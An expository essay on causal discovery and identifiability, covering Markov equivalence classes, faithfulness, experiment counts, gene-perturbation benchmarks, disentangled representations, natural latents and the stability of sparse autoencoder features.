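Raf activates Mek, and Mek activates Erk. Raf and Erk are therefore correlated, but if these were the only three molecules, Raf would carry no information about Erk once Mek was known. The reversed chain, Raf ← Mek ← Erk, and the common-cause graph, Raf ← Mek → Erk, imply the same independence. In Raf → Mek ← Erk, however, Mek is a common effect, or collider, so Raf and Erk are independent until Mek is known, like the two illnesses in the hospital example.

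In 1990 Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs without loops imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. If the causes are linked, they are dependent anyway, so the conditional independences don't reveal the collider. All the graphs that agree in these two respects form a Markov equivalence class.

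Graphs in the same class can disagree completely about an intervention. Let X, Z and Y each be 0 or 1, and let XOR ("exclusive or") give 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the chain X → Z → Y, X is a fair coin and

Z = X XOR N₁
Y = Z XOR N₂,

where each noise term is 1 with probability 0.1. Each variable is thus a copy of the one before it, with a 10% chance of a flip. The reversed chain starts with Y as the fair coin, and Z and X are the copies. In both chains, a combination's probability is one half times 0.9 for each neighbouring pair that agrees and 0.1 for each that doesn't. The combination 1, 1, 1 has probability 0.405 either way, for instance, and 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.005.

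Under do(X=1), the forward chain gives Y = 1 if neither copy flips or both do, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the reversed chain, Y is a coin toss that comes before X, so the probability is 0.5. Unlike the 80% table, these data contain a conditional independence, but both chains imply it, so it can't distinguish them.

Classes vary enormously in size. A chain of n variables belongs to a class of n graphs, since any of its variables can come first, with all the arrows pointing away from it. The chain-rule graphs, which link every pair of variables, form a single class, which has 39,916,800 members for 11 variables. Other graphs have so many colliders that each is the only member of its class. Steven Gillispie and Michael Perlman counted the classes for up to ten variables by computer and found that the average class had fewer than four members.

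The T-cell graph is well above that average. Wherever two of its 17 arrows meet, the two causes have a link of their own, so none of its colliders leaves a trace. Counting the possible orientations gives 336 equivalent graphs: 56 arrangements of PKA, PKC and the six proteins downstream of them, times 6 arrangements of PLC-γ, PIP2 and PIP3. PKA comes first among its eight proteins in 84 of these graphs, and Akt does in 24. If the 17 arrows are right, then, perfect knowledge of the independences in undisturbed cells would not fix the direction of a single one. (Assumptions about the noise, like those for correlated pairs, could still distinguish them.)

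### Faithfulness and the thermostat

The chain-rule graphs fit any distribution, so the Markov condition alone never justifies leaving out an arrow. Learning which links are missing also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption excludes most of the mathematically possible patterns of independence. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) reports that four variables can show 18,300 different sets of conditional independences, of which only 185 correspond to a loop-free graph without hidden variables.

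A good thermostat violates the assumption. Let O be the outdoor temperature, H the heating and T the indoor temperature, each as a deviation from its average, and let

T = O + H + N,

where N stands for open doors and other disturbances. An ideal thermostat sets H = −O. The indoor temperature is then equal to N, which has nothing to do with the heating. Anyone who assumed faithfulness would conclude from these data that heating doesn't warm the house. Under do(H=0), which holds the heating at its average, T = O + N, and the house gets cold whenever the weather does.

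Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines defended faithfulness in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Their best-known argument is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Take a linear example from Robins and colleagues in which X is smoking, Y is a measure of disease and Z is a hidden common cause:

X = 0.9Z + noise
Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise.

All three variables have variance 1, so the correlation of X and Y is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, even though smoking has a large effect. But a slight change in any coefficient makes the correlation nonzero. The combinations that cancel exactly form a surface with no volume in the space of all combinations, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would cancel with probability zero. Robins and colleagues add that many statisticians already rely on faithfulness without naming it, for example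 when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

A thermostat's settings are not drawn at random. The philosopher Holly Andersen argued in 2013 that we should expect violations of faithfulness in systems that evolution or engineers have shaped to keep something constant. Living cells regulate many of their own quantities this way, so the coincidence argument seems weakest in the kind of system that Sachs and colleagues studied.

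Robins and colleagues, including Spirtes and Scheines, raised a different problem, which remains even if exact cancellations never happen. If we know that the true model is faithful, there are pointwise consistent procedures, meaning that their probability of a wrong conclusion falls to zero as the sample grows, whichever faithful model is true. Uniform consistency is stronger because it requires one sample size to keep the probability of error low for all these models at once. Robins and colleagues proved that no procedure is uniformly consistent when there may be hidden common causes or the order of events is unknown.

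This is because the effects in a model can come arbitrarily close to cancelling. If the coefficient of −0.8 in the smoking example is −0.79 instead, the model is faithful and the correlation is 0.009. With 5,400 observations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.014, so a test would usually fail to detect the correlation, and the algorithm would report that smoking has no effect. A larger sample would make this correlation detectable, but there would still be models too close to cancelling for a test to detect. Robins and colleagues also proved that no valid confidence interval for the effect is guaranteed to shrink as the sample grows.

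In 2013 Caroline Uhler, Garvesh Raskutti, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu proved that near-violations can fill a surprisingly large part of the space of possible coefficients. Suppose, for example, that X affects Z directly with strength c and through Y with strength ab, where a, b and c are random numbers between −1 and 1. The total effect, c + ab, is never exactly zero in practice, but it is within 0.05 of zero about 5% of the time. With 11 variables there are 55 pairs, and each pair has 512 sets of other variables to condition on, so effects could nearly cancel in up to 28,160 combinations.

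Defenders of the approach have replied by weakening the faithfulness assumption, since some violations of it are detectable. Suppose two unlinked proteins are both linked to a third, and are independent whether or not we condition on it. No faithful graph fits this pattern, so an algorithm can leave the links to the third protein undirected. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* argues that procedures designed for the weaker assumption are also more reliable when full faithfulness holds.

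Spirtes and Jiji Zhang went further in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects*. For linear models with normal noise and no hidden common causes, they assumed that in every trio of mutually linked variables, the relevant partial correlations are at least a fixed fraction of the direct effect, so a strong direct effect cannot coincide with a tiny correlation. This assumption makes uniform guarantees possible, which answers the mathematical objection for those models. But the researcher must know something about the strength of effects in advance, and the result doesn't cover the smoking example, which has a hidden cause.

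An experiment that overrides the thermostat shows what heating does, but experiments don't prevent every cancellation. If X raises Z directly and lowers it by the same amount through Y, randomizing X will show no effect on Z unless the experimenter also holds Y fixed.

### Ten experiments or four

An experiment on a molecule shows the direction of each of its links, because only the links to its effects remain. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) turned this into a general criterion in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*. Two graphs from the same Markov equivalence class remain indistinguishable under a set of experiments if, for each experiment, deleting the arrows into its targets leaves both graphs with the same links. Graphs that meet this criterion form an interventional equivalence class.

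In the XOR example, an experiment on X identifies the forward chain, because Z responds only in that graph. It can't distinguish the reversed chain from the graph in which Z affects both X and Y. An experiment on Z distinguishes all three, because only Y responds in the forward chain, only X responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the remaining graph.

The criterion requires every variable to be left alone in at least one experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann illustrate this with two variables. If the only data come from an intervention on X, then "Y causes X" and "no link" look the same, because the intervention removes the association that would distinguish them. Adding observational data solves the problem.

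The chemicals in the T-cell study mainly targeted five of the measured molecules: PKC, PKA, Mek, Akt and PIP2. If they were perfect interventions on those five, and if the 17 links are right, the criterion fixes the direction of 16 of them. The exception is the link between PLC-γ and PIP3, which is also the one the algorithm got backwards. The theory would lead us to expect this, but it may be partly luck, since the algorithm could also have made mistakes elsewhere.

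Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, assumed the Markov condition, faithfulness, no loops, no hidden common causes and enough data to know every distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, if nothing is known about the graph in advance and each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph with more than two variables, because at least one variable in every linked pair has then been randomized. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary. If every pair of variables is linked, and two variables next to each other in the causal order have never been randomized, the data are the same whichever one causes the other. Choosing each experiment after seeing the results of the last doesn't reduce the worst-case number, which is 10 for 11 proteins.

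Experiments that randomize several variables at once are far more efficient. Each of the 11 proteins can have its own four-digit binary code, since there are 16 such codes. The first experiment randomizes every protein whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes every protein whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two proteins differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of them, which determines the direction of a link between them. Four experiments are therefore enough, and for N variables the number is about log₂ N. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) worked out the best sets of experiments for various other settings.

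These are worst cases. For the T-cell graph, observational data and three single-molecule experiments, on PKA, Mek and PIP3, would be enough. The experiment on PKA alone would orient 13 of the 14 arrows in PKA's group of eight proteins, some directly and others because reversing them would create a loop or a new collider. But a researcher would have to choose the right three molecules without knowing the graph.

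### Hidden causes and imperfect drugs

The small numbers depend heavily on there being no hidden common causes. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, compares two graphs. The first has the chain X → Y → Z, one hidden cause of X and Z, and another of Y and Z. The second adds a direct arrow from X to Z. Eberhardt gives equations for both graphs that produce the same observational distribution and the same results in every experiment on a single variable. The two models differ only when someone sets X and Y at the same time.

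In the worst case, fixing the causal graph of N variables requires at least one experiment that intervenes on all but one of them. For eleven proteins in a cell, that would mean controlling ten at once and measuring the eleventh.

The task is much easier if the equations are assumed to be linear. Let a, b and c be the strengths of X → Y, Y → Z and the possible direct arrow X → Z. An experiment on X gives its effect on Y, which is a, and its total effect on Z, which is ab + c. An experiment on Y gives b, and subtracting ab from the total effect gives c, even if hidden causes affect the variables. This method works for any number of variables, even without faithfulness.

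| Hidden common causes | Equations | Experiments that suffice for 11 variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10, on one variable each |
| None | Any | 4, on several variables each |
| None | Linear, with non-normal noise | 0 |
| Possible | Linear | 11, on one variable each |
| Possible | Any | 11, on ten variables each |

The counts for unrestricted equations assume faithfulness, including in the experiments. Without it, even the count in the last row may not hold. Eberhardt constructs a model in which X directly affects Z, but the effect averages out over the hidden variables, so no experiment on X, Y and Z can reveal it. It is not known whether such cases are common.

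Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, asked what the most informative experiments could reveal. They compared all the data that each graph could produce, whereas Eberhardt's example concerns one particular set of equations. Experiments on the measured variables cannot reveal some differences between graphs, such as whether two variables share one hidden common cause or several. Researchers can learn everything else by intervening on every possible subset of the measured variables, which for 11 proteins means 2,047 experiments. They only need to be able to set each variable to one value. This matters for something like smoking, since researchers can ask people to stop but not to start.

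When there are hidden causes, independences also capture less of the information in observational data. In *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025), the same three researchers sorted graphs with a known order of variables into observationally equivalent classes. Independences single out 10 of the 15 classes for three measured variables, but fewer than a tenth of the classes for four. The remaining information is in other constraints, such as the kind of inequality that limited the share of never-takers in the cholestyramine trial.

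So far, interventions have fully controlled their targets, but biologists often have to settle for soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. This can affect which graphs can be told apart, but only if there are hidden common causes. In *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025) take the chain X → Z → Y with a hidden common cause of Z and Y, and ask whether X also affects Y directly. Setting Z from outside leaves X and Y dependent if X affects Y directly, and independent otherwise. After a soft intervention on Z, X still affects Z, so X and Y are dependent in both graphs.

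Some of the drugs in the T-cell study may not fit either description. U0126 prevents Mek from activating Erk, but the cytometer measured how much of the Mek was phosphorylated, not how active it was. A drug like this changes Erk's equation more than it sets the recorded value of Mek, so an algorithm that deletes the arrows into Mek models the experiment incorrectly.

### Which arrows are in dispute

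Hundreds of later papers have used the T-cell data to test causal discovery algorithms, usually by counting how many arrows of a reference graph an algorithm recovers. The reference graph varies between papers. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) uses one with 17 arrows, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses one with 20. The biologists' consensus graph contains a loop, which most algorithms can't represent, and *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) suggests that this is why benchmark versions often differ by an arrow or two. Sachs and colleagues thought feedback loops were also the most likely reason for the three arrows their analysis missed.

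*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) lists the most problematic edge directions. In textbooks, Raf activates Mek, but several algorithms infer the reverse. PIP2 and PIP3 affect each other in the consensus network, so either direction is defensible. Studies also differ on the directions in the triangle of PKA, PKC and p38.

Some of the links themselves are doubtful. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) applied a new statistical test and three existing ones to four disputed links. For three of those links, none of the tests supported the arrow in the consensus network. In *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013), Joris Mooij and Tom Heskes reanalysed the data and found a graph that resembled the consensus less than the original one did, yet its unexpected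 arrows explained the data quite well. A low score on this benchmark could therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the reference graph is wrong, or that these cells behaved differently from the ones in the textbooks.

Marco Scutari and Radhakrishnan Nagarajan reported in *On Identifying Significant Edges in Graphical Models of Molecular Networks* (2011) that they had recovered the directions of the links from unperturbed cells alone, which seems to contradict the count of 336 equivalent graphs. If the 17-arrow graph is correct, those directions cannot have come from independences. An estimated graph with fewer links can contain colliders that the full graph lacks, and a search algorithm can favour one of several equally good graphs for reasons unrelated to the data. Either could produce directions that match the textbooks, but I wouldn't rely on either to produce correct directions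 for a network nobody has studied before.

When data from all the conditions are pooled, a drug that raises two otherwise unrelated proteins makes them correlated, because both are high in the treated cells and low in the others. An algorithm may then draw an arrow between them unless its input includes which cells received which drug.

### From 11 proteins to hundreds of genes

Geneticists can now perform far more single-variable experiments than they could in 2005. In a method called Perturb-seq, they use CRISPR to suppress one gene per cell and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in that cell. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) analysed 521 genes from such experiments. By the formulas above, 521 variables require up to 520 single-gene experiments, or 10 if each experiment suppresses a large share of the genes at once. A cell would be unlikely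 to survive the suppression of so many genes.

The theorems also assume perfect data. The Perturb-seq experiment averaged 141 cells for each suppressed gene, so the average activity of any other gene has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, and the experiment can easily miss a weak effect. Thousands of genes outside the 521 could be hidden common causes, and so could a cell's stage in its division cycle, whose effect the researchers tried to remove statistically.

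The best-known test of whether interventions help is CausalBench, which Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues built from more than 200,000 perturbed cells of two human cell lines. These genes have no trusted causal graph, so CausalBench scores a predicted arrow from gene A to gene B by whether B's activity changes in cells where A is suppressed. In the first comparison, methods that used the interventional data did no better than methods that used only observational data, although the interventional methods had clearly done better in simulations.

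Part of the explanation is computational, because the number of possible graphs grows so fast that many algorithms could only handle small groups of genes at a time. *PACER* (2026), which introduces a faster method, still describes large graphs as computationally prohibitive for existing interventional approaches. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) returns to simulated data, where researchers can introduce one complication at a time and see which makes the methods fail.

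Interventional data proved more useful in a public competition based on CausalBench. One of the strongest entries ranked pairs of genes by how much the average activity of one changed when the other was suppressed, without searching for a graph. This works well partly because it is close to what CausalBench measures. If suppressing gene A changes the activity of gene B, that doesn't show whether A acts on B directly or through other genes, but someone choosing a drug target may only need to know the total effect.

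## Images and their hidden factors

Geneticists can measure the activity of the genes they suppress. The pixels in a photograph, however, depend on factors that the camera does not record directly, such as an object's position, size and colour. These are latent factors, unmeasured variables from which a model generates the measured data. An algorithm that receives only the images has to work out what the factors are before anyone can ask what intervening on one of them would do.

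Machine-learning researchers call a representation of images disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to only one factor. With such a representation, someone could move an object in a picture without changing its size.

### Two normal factors and a rotation

Suppose every image shows a white disc on a black background, and only its horizontal position P and its size S vary. Measure both as deviations from their averages, and let them be independent and standard normal. A rival model uses the factors

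A = (P + S)/√2 and B = (S − P)/√2.

A and B are also standard normal. Their covariance is (var S − var P)/2 = 0, so they are independent too. The rival model samples A and B, computes P = (A − B)/√2 and S = (A + B)/√2, and then renders the disc. This model produces the same distribution of images as the original.

The intervention do(P=2) shifts the disc to the right without changing its size. In the rival model, do(A=2) gives a disc that is, on average, 1.41 units further right and 1.41 units larger. If the rival model is wrong, nothing in the world corresponds to setting A while leaving B alone, but no collection of images could show this.

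Rotating P and S by 45 degrees gives A and B, and any other angle works just as well. Psychologists, who explain scores on many mental tests by a few underlying abilities, have long known this problem as factor rotation. If a verbal and a numerical ability explain the scores, a general ability and a tendency to be better with words than with numbers explain them equally well.

### Non-normal factors

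If P and S are uniform instead, the possible pairs fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. A and B are still uncorrelated, but when A has its largest possible value, B must be 0, so they are not independent. A model that requires independent factors therefore rules out this rotation.

In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that this works for linear mixtures in general. If each measured variable is a weighted sum of independent factors, there are at least as many measured variables as factors, and at most one factor is normal, then the data determine the weights. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities, which is especially simple with two factors. Rescaling the data so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1 leaves only a rotation unknown, apart from a possible mirror image. Suppose that rotating the true factors s₁ and s₂ by an angle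 θ gave another independent pair. The logarithm of an independent pair's joint density is a function of one variable plus a function of the other, so differentiating it once with respect to each variable gives zero. Written in terms of the true factors, this condition is

sin θ cos θ × (L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)) = 0,

where L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of the true factors' densities. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or changes their signs, or the two second derivatives are equal for all values of s₁ and s₂. They can only be equal everywhere if both are constant, and a density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is normal.

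Independent component analysis looks for the factors by searching for the weighted sums of the data whose distributions are furthest from normal, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. The order, sign and scale of the factors remain unknown, but this rarely matters.

### Why images are harder

Images depend nonlinearly on factors such as an object's position. Averaging a picture of a white disc on the left with a picture of one on the right gives two grey discs, not one white disc in the middle. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixing is nonlinear, the ambiguity about the factors returns, whatever their distributions.

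*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent factors, each uniform between −1 and 1. Each point inside a circle of radius 0.9 is rotated around the centre by 3.6 × (0.9 − r) radians, where r is its distance from the centre. Points on the circle do not move, points halfway in make about a quarter turn, and points near the centre make slightly more than half a turn. Each thin ring rotates as a whole, so the points still fill the square evenly. The new coordinates are therefore also uniform and independent, but each now depends on both original factors.

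Mistakes on this subject are easy to make. Ghosh and colleagues devised the example as a counterexample to a theorem that Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan proposed in 2021. The theorem implied that factors are unique if the range of each doesn't depend on the values of the others. Wang and Jordan added an assumption in a revised version.

Darmois's method for calculating independent noise poses an even greater problem for identifying hidden factors. For any smooth feature of two-dimensional data, even one that mixes the true factors, the method constructs a second feature that is independent of the first. Together, the two features fully account for the data. Independence alone therefore can't identify the true factors.

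### The disentanglement theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for two or more factors. If the factors are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new factors with the same joint distribution, where every new factor depends on every old one.

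1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the share of cases with a lower value. The percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile. The factors are now independent and standard normal.
3. Rotate or reflect them so that every new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. As with P and S, the results are still independent and standard normal.
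4. Convert the new coordinates back into percentiles.
5. Convert these percentiles into values with the factors' original distributions.

For two factors, step 3 can use the mixtures 0.6a − 0.8b and −0.8a − 0.6b. An image whose position is at the 90th percentile and whose size is at the 50th has normal values of 1.28 and 0. The mixtures are then 0.77 and −1.03, and the new percentiles are about 78 and 15. If the position moves to the 50th percentile and the size stays the same, both new factors move to the 50th percentile, so changing one true factor changes both new ones. Other weights in step 3 give other transformations, so there are infinitely many.

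A rival model can then sample the new factors, undo the five steps and produce the image as before. Both models generate the same images with the same probabilities, so an algorithm given only the images can't determine which model is true. Any representation that is disentangled under one model is entangled under the other.

Locatello and colleagues point out that this should not surprise anyone who knows the literature on causality. The theorem doesn't show that disentanglement is hopeless in practice, because it places no restrictions on how the images arise from the factors. Real images might have some structure that a well-chosen algorithm is biased toward. An experiment was needed to find out whether existing algorithms had such a bias.

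### What the random seed did

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, one neural network compresses each image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and another reconstructs the image from them. The variants add different penalties meant to make each number correspond to one factor. The team trained each method on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, which produced more than 12,000 models. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the networks' starting weights. The data sets contained simple pictures of shapes, cars and toys, and one had patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds. The true factors were known, so the team could calculate six disentanglement scores for each model.

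On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with a poor setting to beat a run with a good one.

Researchers couldn't reliably recognise the lucky runs without knowing the true factors, because measures that don't require them, such as how accurately a model reconstructs the images, had no consistent relation to the scores. Reusing the settings that had done best on one data set hardly helped either. On a different data set, they did at least as well as a random choice 59% of the time, and 55% of the time if the score was different too.

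The experiment's results are consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it. Some of the variation between seeds may have come from training that got stuck at a poor solution, and the team fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), which reports a larger version of the experiment with over 14,000 models, also found that the scores don't always match on what counts as disentangled, so some of the differences between models could come from how they were scored.

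The study changed what researchers expect from a paper on disentanglement. Earlier papers typically proposed a new penalty and reported better scores, without proving that the method could recover the true factors. Locatello and colleagues asked future authors to state any assumptions and labels their methods rely on. They also asked for a demonstrated practical benefit, because they had found no evidence that disentangled models learn new tasks from fewer examples. Researchers in independent component analysis had already begun proving what additional information makes nonlinear factors identifiable. Later papers on such proofs regularly cite the 2019 theorem to explain why the proofs are needed.

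### Labels, time and clusters

Suppose each disc image has a label, day or night. The position P has the same distribution under both labels, but the size S varies more at night, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. We can compare how common each image is at night and by day. The unknown mixing turns densities of factors into densities of images, but it does so in the same way under both labels, so it cancels out of the ratio:

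log(density at night / density by day) = (3/8)S² − log 2.

The left side depends only on the labelled images, so it determines S² for every image, however complicated the mixing is. A third label under which the variance of P changes would determine P² in the same way. The twist inside the circle no longer gives a rival model, because it would make these ratios depend on the wrong factors.

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that hidden factors can be identified with the help of a label, which can be almost any additional measurement, such as a class or a time. The factors must be independent given the label, and their distributions must change enough from one label value to another, which requires at least one more value than there are factors. The paper also shows that without a label, the factors are unidentifiable whatever their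 distribution, even if they are not independent.

The data usually determine a separate transformation of each factor rather than the factor itself. In the disc example, S² shows how far a disc is from the average size, but not whether it is larger or smaller. For some families of distributions, the data determine only linear mixtures of the transformed factors. This can happen when only the factors' means differ between labels.

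In a video, each factor must be independent of the other factors' values both at the same moment and at every earlier one. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that these extra constraints make the factors identifiable if they have enough structure over time.

Researchers can also restrict the mixing instead of adding data. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the factors form normally distributed clusters and that the mixing consists of linear pieces, as in many neural networks. No one needs to know which cluster an image belongs to. Such models can approximate any distribution, so the assumptions barely limit how well a model can fit the data, and a good fit is therefore little evidence that they are true.

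In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that log ratios like the one above underlie many of these results, including some about interventions. They also warn that two models can agree under every label in the data and still disagree under a new one, such as dusk.

### One intervention per factor

So far the factors have been unrelated, but factors can also affect one another. In outdoor photographs, for example, the height of the sun affects the length of the shadows. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover both the factors and the causal graph that connects them.

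Without interventions, photographs can't distinguish this graph from one with no arrows. Let Z₁ be the height of the sun and Z₂ = bZ₁ + N₂ the length of the shadow, where N₂ is noise independent of Z₁. A rival model can use Z₁ and N₂ as its factors and compute the shadow length as part of the mixing that draws the image. It produces the same photographs, but its factors are independent, so its graph has no arrows. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) applies this argument to linear models in general. It also proves that if each intervention targets a single factor, researchers need at least one intervention on each factor in the worst case. When the variables are measured directly, one fewer intervention is enough.

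One intervention per factor is also enough in several settings, provided that each intervention cuts its target off from its causes. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves this for factors that affect one another linearly, even if the mixing is nonlinear. Its proof requires interventions that leave the target random instead of fixing it at one value. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that when everything is linear and the noise is non-normal, one intervention per factor is enough even if there are more factors than measured variables.

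Soft interventions, which don't cut a factor off from its causes, determine less of the causal model. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recovers the whole graph from soft interventions with unknown targets, but some factors remain mixed with some of their direct causes. The method also needs data from many sufficiently different environments, at least 16 for three factors with an arrow between every pair.

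### About log d interventions on many factors

If each intervention can target several factors, far fewer are needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that, under several conditions, a number of interventions proportional to log d is enough for d factors, even if the researcher doesn't know which factors each one targets.

- Every measured variable is a weighted sum of the factors without measurement error, and no factor's pattern of weights is a combination of the other factors' patterns.
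- The factors affect one another linearly and without loops, and their noise terms are independent.
- An intervention holds all its targets at exactly zero, their average value.
- For any two factors, there is an intervention that targets one but not the other, and another that does the reverse.
- There are also data without interventions, under two noise settings. The ratio between a factor's noise variances in the two settings is different for each factor.

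An example with six factors and four interventions, numbered 1 to 4, shows how the method works. Each intervention targets three factors, and a different pair of interventions targets each factor. Under intervention 3, only the three factors it does not target vary, so the data fill a three-dimensional slice of the space of possible measurements. Under intervention 4, the data fill another such slice. The factor targeted by interventions 1 and 2 is the only one that varies under both 3 and 4, so the two slices meet in a single line, whose direction gives that factor's weights.

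The researcher can work out the unknown targets from how many dimensions different slices share. The weights determine the factors, up to order and scale. The two noise settings then identify the causal graph, for much the same reason that a change in variance between day and night identified the size of the disc.

By the same counting, 100 factors require nine interventions, or 100 if each intervention targets only one factor. This rate of growth can't be improved, since even researchers who could measure every factor and knew every target would need about log d interventions for d factors.

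| Additional information | Mixing | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, non-normal factors | Linear | Order, sign and scale |
| A measured label | Nonlinear | Order and a transformation of each factor, sometimes also a linear mixture |
| Normally distributed clusters | Linear pieces | A linear mixture and shift; with stronger assumptions, only order, scale and zero point |
| A soft intervention on each factor | Linear | How each factor mixes with its direct and indirect causes; which causes are direct |
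| A perfect intervention on each factor | Linear | Order and scale |
| About log d interventions on several factors | Linear | Order and scale |

Lee and colleagues also calculate how much data the method needs, which most earlier work left open. The method can recover an arrow only if its effect is strong enough, and the minimum strength is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. But the method's conditions are hard to meet. Images don't mix their factors linearly, as the disc example illustrates, and few experiments can hold half of the hidden factors at exactly their average. Lee and colleagues suggest experiments that perturb several genes at once as a more natural application.

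### Natural latents

A different approach is to ask which factors any two good models would have to share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent factors. X₁ and X₂ must be independent given each agent's factor, a condition called mediation, so each factor has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her factor is a function of Bob's, whatever factor Bob uses.

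They answer that Alice can be certain if and only if her factor also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to work out the factor's value. A factor that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose Alice's factor is redundant but Bob's factor leaves its value uncertain. Then X₁ would still carry information about X₂ after Bob's factor was known, because Alice's factor can be determined from either X₁ or X₂. That contradicts mediation. For the other direction, suppose Alice's factor is a function of every mediating factor Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so Alice's factor must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well.

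The colour of a bicycle is a plausible example of a natural latent. Any small patch of the frame shows the colour, and the colour is a natural latent for two distant patches if they have nothing else in common. The temperature of a gas is another plausible example, since a thermometer anywhere in the container gives nearly the same reading.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also has an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the other were heads, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The approximate theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

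Many correlated quantities have no natural latent. In the 80% table, all four combinations of X and Y occur, so anything that can be worked out from X alone and from Y alone must be a constant. But a constant doesn't explain why X and Y agree so often. Two agents who fit that table perfectly may therefore have latent factors that they can't translate into each other's terms.

Even a shared natural latent doesn't settle causal questions. Suppose a switch and a lamp are always either both on or both off. Their common state is a natural latent. Alice may think the switch controls the lamp, while Bob thinks a hidden timer controls both. Their factors translate perfectly into each other, but Alice and Bob disagree about what happens to the lamp when somebody flips the switch.

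### Are the features inside neural networks unique?

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents could help people and AI systems understand each other's concepts. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to look for such concepts in neural networks. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and describes each list as a sum of a few of these directions. Many of the directions, called features, seem to have a clear meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

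If the features were the network's own building blocks, training a second autoencoder on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

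Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic picture. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the older and smaller model GPT-2. A feature from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features mattered much more for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next word, while the unstable ones tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. (The figures of 30% and 75% come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they don't contradict each other.)

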